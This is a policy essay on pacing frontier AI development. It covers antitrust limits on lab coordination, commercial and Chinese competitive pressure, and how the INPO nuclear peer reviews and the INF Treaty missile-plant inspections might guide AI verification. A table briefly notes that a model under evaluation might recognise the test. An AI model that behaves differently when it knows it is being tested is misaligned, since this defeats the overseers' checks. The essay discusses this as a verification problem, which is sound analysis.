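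When labs say publicly that AI should slow down, that does not clearly amount to an agreement to slow it, because American courts generally require more than parallel behaviour or shared opinions to prove an agreement. But the case gives a lab's lawyers a reason to object to the kind of conditional promise that would make coordination possible, because a plaintiff could call it an offer.

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought the combination would protect incumbents from challengers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of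 commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Other officials have argued that the labs don't need one. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that he had in mind a 2014 policy statement, in which the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. That statement covers technical information such as attack signatures, and doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

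In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One said industries have a long history of using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding that engineers had defended as protecting public safety. That expert doubted that the law allows other kinds of benefits to offset harm to competition. If the expert is right, courts might not consider safety, the labs' best argument for a slower pace.

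The Lawfare article argues that real and perceived legal uncertainty discourages labs from collaborating on safety, that this problem is most acute for a coordinated pause, and that labs need clearer legal protection.

The critics are right that labs can share incident reports and testing methods without an antitrust exemption, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their tests in 2025. Their argument is weaker for an agreement on pace. A lab could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned arrangement. The request could cover a narrow arrangement, such as a waiting period that each lab adopts separately, with evaluators confirming compliance to a government office. A favourable letter would reassure the labs that the department did not intend to challenge the arrangement, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

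A law that imposed the same pace on every lab would largely avoid the problem, because the labs would not need to agree with one another. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for such a mandate. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models. Embedded evaluators could check this fairly easily, since any large training run would be a breach.

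*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. This makes some kind of AI law more likely, but how it would address the pace of AI development is unsettled, and President Trump can still veto it.

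### Investors and suppliers

Commercial pressure discourages labs from holding back. Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei published his first essay, and xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development and infrastructure, as Outlook India noted. Holland & Knight listed directors' duties to shareholders among the legal risks of a pacing agreement. Directors could more easily defend a delay that the law imposed on every competitor than a voluntary one.

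Some critics have the opposite concern, that pacing would benefit Anthropic's investors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing its share sale when it proposed slowing the race. He agreed that competition was pushing companies towards worse practices, but asked whether the industry should regulate itself. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argued that the plan would burden new companies and favour established ones.

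The game supports part of this complaint, even if the leader is sincere. Suppose a shared slower pace would preserve the current ranking, so that holding back is worth 7 to the leader and 3 to a trailing lab. If the other payoffs stay the same, the leader will comply when evaluators catch at least 38% of breaches, but the trailing lab will comply only when they catch at least 88%. The leader would therefore find it easier to recommend pacing than its rivals would to accept it. An agreement could narrow this gap by letting labs below the frontier continue at full speed until they reach an agreed level of capability, though the leader would have to accept that others will catch up.

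Suppliers also have a financial interest in how fast the labs move. Nvidia sells chips to most of the labs and would probably sell fewer if they all slowed down. In June 2025, more than a year before the essay, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that companies that want to develop it safely should do so in the open. Despite Nvidia's interest, his point about openness is still a fair objection to a plan that leaves much of the evidence with a handful of companies and the evaluators they choose.

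### Labs and countries outside the agreement

Even a national law would leave some developers out. Under the June framework behind Anthropic's draft bill, the rules would cover only companies that train very large models and have either AI revenue above $500 million a year or an AI research budget above $1 billion a year. A new lab with no revenue and a research budget of $900 million would be exempt. The thresholds protect small companies from heavy costs, but a lab of that size could become the outside rival that reduces what everyone else gains from holding back. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by basing coverage on what a model can do as well as on its developer's finances.

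Of the outside rivals, Amodei worries most about those in China. His third step is for the United States and other democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposed starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and required tests of powerful models before release. A mutual "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement could follow. He thought a full global pause was unlikely because compliance would be extremely difficult to verify.

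Amodei proposed combining these talks with tighter limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection against theft and copying of American models. He argued that if the United States widened its lead over the next three to five years, both sides would have more room to negotiate limits. In November, a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a customer accused of helping supply restricted chips to China, prompted a push in Congress for stricter controls.

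The two halves of this plan partly conflict. Export controls protect the American lead, but they also give China less reason to join an agreement that would keep it in second place. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. It also reports that Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins."

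thezvi thinks that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to restrain China. If he is right, China's absence reduces R only slightly and two American labs could still keep an agreement between themselves. If Chinese labs are only a few months behind, R could fall close to P within a year, and the American labs would have little reason to continue.

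The narrow agreements are a sensible place to start because neither country gains much commercially from breaking them. Chinese and American labs lose almost no sales by refusing to help someone build a biological weapon. By September the two governments had taken a smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline carries only what each side chooses to report. A speed limit would be far harder to verify, since each country would need some way to inspect training inside the other's labs.

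## How rivals elsewhere have accepted inspection

American nuclear utilities have sent inspectors into one another's plants since the early 1980s. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union posted inspectors at the gates of each other's missile factories, and the Americans stayed for 21 years. The parties in both cases started with good reasons to keep outsiders away, so these precedents help show what labs and governments would need before accepting something similar.

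### The utilities' own inspectors

The Three Mile Island accident happened at one company's reactor, but it hurt the whole industry. In its review of how other dangerous industries had become safer, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling noted that the public reaction had held back American nuclear power for more than three decades. A presidential commission on Three Mile Island told the utilities to set and police their own standards. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit with a board made up mainly of utility chief executives.

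Many of INPO's inspectors work at other companies' plants. An inspection took five to six weeks, and INPO visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. Bradshaw (2021), a union representative, described a visit to a plant in New York State. Twenty evaluators spent two weeks following jobs in every part of the site and reported five strengths and two areas for improvement. INPO grades plants from 1 (best) to 4, and this one had a 2. Between visits, INPO collects data on matters such as equipment performance and unplanned events. Companies can compare their plants with the rest of the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

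INPO keeps its reviews private but shares them among chief executives, who care about one another's opinion. They meet several times a year, and all of them must attend a meeting on the plant evaluations, where those with poor results explain what went wrong and what they will do about it. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that INPO was "80 percent more serious" than any other organisation he was involved with. He said he always knew what was happening at his nuclear plant but knew less about two of his coal-fired units.

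Poor grades also cost money, because the industry's joint insurance company considers them when it sets premiums. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut a plant or delay its start until they had fixed specific problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% of the time by 2010. Utility executives gave INPO much of the credit. So did Rees in *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews and describes a surprising success for self-regulation. Interviews are good for learning how peer pressure works, but they can't separate its effect from that of the resident inspectors the NRC was adding in the same years.

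### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

INPO's limits showed at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. In December 1984 an INPO evaluation found "clear evidence of declining performance" and called the problems longstanding, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group. A year later INPO concluded that the decline had continued. The company eventually reorganised its management but later admitted that this had not changed attitudes at the plant.

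In March 1987 the NRC confirmed that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The practice was widespread, and shift supervisors and managers knew about it. On at least two occasions, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The NRC ordered both reactors to shut down on 31 March. INPO's president, Zack Pate, called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation".

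INPO had therefore recognised the decline more than two years before the shutdown. Its pressure on the company was too weak to reverse the decline, and because its reviews were private, people living near the plant would not normally have heard the warning. The NRC was worth fearing because it could stop the reactors, and the company could then lose a year or more of production. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, and the company's share of the record $1.25 million fine was at most 0.5% of that.

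The oil spill commission similarly thought self-policing could supplement government oversight but not replace it. As one example, it cited a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, under which the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

### Whether one lab's accident threatens the others

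The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because each company knew that an accident at another could ruin it.

But the utilities mostly served separate territories. A utility in another state did not gain Philadelphia's customers when Peach Bottom closed, and engineers could share a better way to maintain a pump without their utility losing sales.

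AI labs compete for the same customers. Suppose a serious accident at one lab leads either to a crackdown that costs each rival 30% of its revenue, or only to bad press that drives customers away from that lab and raises each rival's revenue by 10%. A rival then loses on average only if the chance of a crackdown is above 25%. A utility with its own territory gains no customers from another utility's bad press, so any chance of a crackdown means it loses on average.

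The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether one lab's failure hurts the others. Anthropic went public in the same month that California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI's accident had evidently not ruined its closest rival. But the voters who said in an exit poll that AI had influenced their choice in November are a threat to every lab, because a new law would bind them all. A catastrophe at one lab would probably hurt the rest, but the smaller failures that inspectors would find most often would hurt them much less. Legislators could strengthen the labs' shared interest in preventing disasters by making every frontier lab contribute to compensation when one of them causes one.

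INPO's way of staffing inspections would also work badly for AI labs. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks in Anthropic's training team would remember what she learned there when she returned to OpenAI. Oil & Gas Journal raised the same concern about drilling companies' proprietary information, as well as a concern about antitrust. With only five labs, two could also easily be lenient with each other. INPO had 26 utilities, so a plant's inspectors could come from companies that the plant's own staff would not inspect soon.

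The chief executives' meeting would be easier to copy. Independent evaluators could grade each lab on how it monitors its agents, protects its models and responds to incidents, and the chief executives could see all the grades and question the lab with the worst. They would not discuss methods, prices or release dates. This would be a small burden on the labs, but Peach Bottom suggests that someone outside the meeting must be able to stop a lab that ignores its peers.

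### Inspectors at the missile plants

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of about 300 to 3,400 miles. Verifying the ban was hardest at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals. Its missile plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. To tell them apart, inspectors had to find a 20-centimetre difference inside a sealed canister. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a copy of an official American history.

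Each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could watch the exits and patrol the fence but could not enter the plant. The first teams, of 24 Americans and 21 Soviets plus their leader, started work in July 1988. The Soviet team watched a factory at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987. The United States had less to hide there and accepted the inspectors largely for reciprocity.

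Under the treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the plant had to declare any shipment large and heavy enough to be a banned missile or its longest stage. Inspectors at the gate could weigh and measure every vehicle, but had to let the smaller ones go without further inspection. The plant had to prove any claim that a large container held something else. When a canister held a missile, inspectors could measure the canister, take an image of the contents and, eight times a year, look inside with the missile still in place.

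At Magna, Soviet inspectors used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to check whether cargo exceeded 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter, the size of a Pershing II first stage. About 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week, and the inspectors needed only to glance at most of them.

These rules protected other secrets by limiting what the inspectors could learn. The host country's escorts observed and signed for each measurement. The monthly report contained little more than counts and dimensions, and the host could add comments. Both governments kept a copy. Each side could reject individual inspectors. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who worked at Votkinsk, recalled that 30 people lived on about two and a half acres and could leave only under escort, after asking a full day ahead.

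The eight openings a year would have been a weak check on their own. If the plant shipped 80 missiles in a year and four were disguised SS-20s, opening eight canisters at random would find at least one SS-20 only about 35% of the time. So the Americans saw CargoScan, an X-ray machine that could check every missile, as essential to the arrangement.

### The dispute over the X-ray machine

The United States declared CargoScan ready in early 1990. Soviet officials objected to its data storage, operating procedures and radiation safety. According to *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (Los Angeles Times, 1990), their underlying concern was that the machine might photograph more than the missile's dimensions.

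On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviets refused to let it through the scanner. The Americans kept it under watch in a shelter for eight days. On 9 March plant officials announced it was leaving. The inspectors had the canister opened and looked inside, but that missile and two more left without a scan. US Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart. Lifflander (2015) called the episode a rare low point for the treaty.

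Experts from both governments then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the treaty allowed the machine to do. The machine was scanning railcars by the end of March. Both governments had reason to settle quickly. They wanted new arms treaties that year, and Baker's officials feared critics would use the dispute against them. The two governments also had the open canister as a fallback, and a joint commission in Geneva that had worked on such practical questions for nearly two years.

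In the same month, it emerged that East Germany had secretly held 24 SS-23s, another banned missile. The Soviet government said it had handed them over before the treaty took effect. The inspectors at Votkinsk, however thorough, could not find missiles that had left before they arrived.

### How the inspections ended

Inspection under the INF Treaty stopped at both plants on 31 May 2001, when the 13 years ran out. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under a second treaty, START, which did not allow X-ray images. They looked at and measured each canister and recorded each missile's unique number, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from DTRA, the US defence agency that ran the site. Russia had a matching right at another plant in Utah, but lost it in April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped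 making the missile concerned.

From June 2001, only Russia had foreign inspectors at a missile plant. The Moscow Times' *START Pact Expires as Negotiators Press On* reported that when START expired in December 2009, Moscow refused to renew the arrangement and complained that Russia had no monitors in the United States. The last Americans left Votkinsk on 4 December. According to Brookings' *The End of START*, this left the United States without a good count of Russia's mobile missiles, which are hard to count once they leave the factory.

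One country had stopped making the missile that gave the other a right to inspect, which did not break the rules of reciprocity. Any AI agreement that ties inspection to a particular technology runs the same risk. The INF Treaty itself lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after years of complaints about Russian violations.

### What inspectors could count in an AI lab

Guarding the exit can work for missiles, which are large, leave by a gate and can't be copied. It would be useless for a trained model, which is a file that can leave over a network in any number of copies. Proposals for checking AI development across borders mostly focus on the chips that training requires.

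*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Miles Brundage and colleagues, described six largely independent methods of verification. Some rely on security features in the chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, such as protected whistleblowers. The paper acknowledged that much of the technology did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and track chips to enforce the cap.

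Inspectors can learn a good deal by counting chips. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and training uses 40% of that capacity. The training run would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the California and New York laws, in about 29 days. A site with 1,000 such chips would need nearly eight years. Inspectors could therefore ignore small sites, much as inspectors at Magna let small vans through, provided that nobody could link a hundred of those sites together.

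| What inspectors could count | How | What they would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at a declared site | Serial numbers and surprise visits | Whether there are chips elsewhere |
| Electricity use | A meter at the site's boundary | What the computing was for |
| Size of a training run | Sealed devices that record chip activity | How capable or safe the model is |
| A model's answers to agreed questions | Tests on the developer's own machines | Whether the developer has another model, or the model recognised the test |

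The second row is the AI version of the problem at Votkinsk, because a data centre that serves customers can look much like one that trains a new model. Traffic between the chips might help to distinguish them, since training a large model usually involves far more of it. But in reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which resembles ordinary use. Inspectors would have nothing like the 20-centimetre difference at Votkinsk to measure, and engineers may eliminate whatever difference the negotiators choose.

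Inspectors could not reliably quantify some important things, such as a model's alignment or how much a new training method improves it. A compute cap also becomes less effective as methods improve, because a lab can get a more capable model from the same number of operations. Judging such matters takes the kind of access that METR has at Anthropic, which a Chinese government inspector is unlikely to get.

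### What this means for the US–China dialogue

In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed on an AI dialogue and a hotline for incidents, but neither measure puts inspectors in the other country's labs. Of the agreements that Amodei has proposed, a ban on AI helping people make biological weapons would be the easiest to check, at least for released models, because each country could put agreed questions to the other's models without seeing how they were trained. Testing powerful models before release would require supervised access to the developer's machines. A limit on how fast AI can improve AI would be the hardest to check, because inspectors would have to know what the machines were being used for.

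A reciprocal agreement can require unequal sacrifices. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union declared 1,846 missiles for destruction and the United States 846, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's official history, but both ended with none. A shared cap on computing would similarly demand more of whichever country had more chips. It would be harder to accept if the limit were so high that only one country could reach it, because the other would be admitting inspectors and getting almost nothing in return.

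The penalty for cheating is a more serious difficulty. A country that smuggled out a few SS-20s gained little, and its rival could respond before there were many more. But a single hidden training run might produce a model that gives a lasting lead, which the rival could not undo by resuming the race. The United States could offer advanced chips in return for inspection and cut off the supply after a breach. China might reasonably doubt that the supply would continue even if it complied, so the agreement would need to specify what counts as a breach and who decides.

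Each government could begin by opening one declared data centre to inspection, which the other would choose from a short list. Inspectors would count the chips, read the electricity meter and report only those numbers. This would prove very little about either country's AI, but both sides would learn what their instruments reveal before anything important depended on them. CargoScan took 21 months from the treaty's entry into force to its first routine scans. At their 2026 pace, labs could train several generations of models in that time, so the technical work should start well before there is an agreement to verify.
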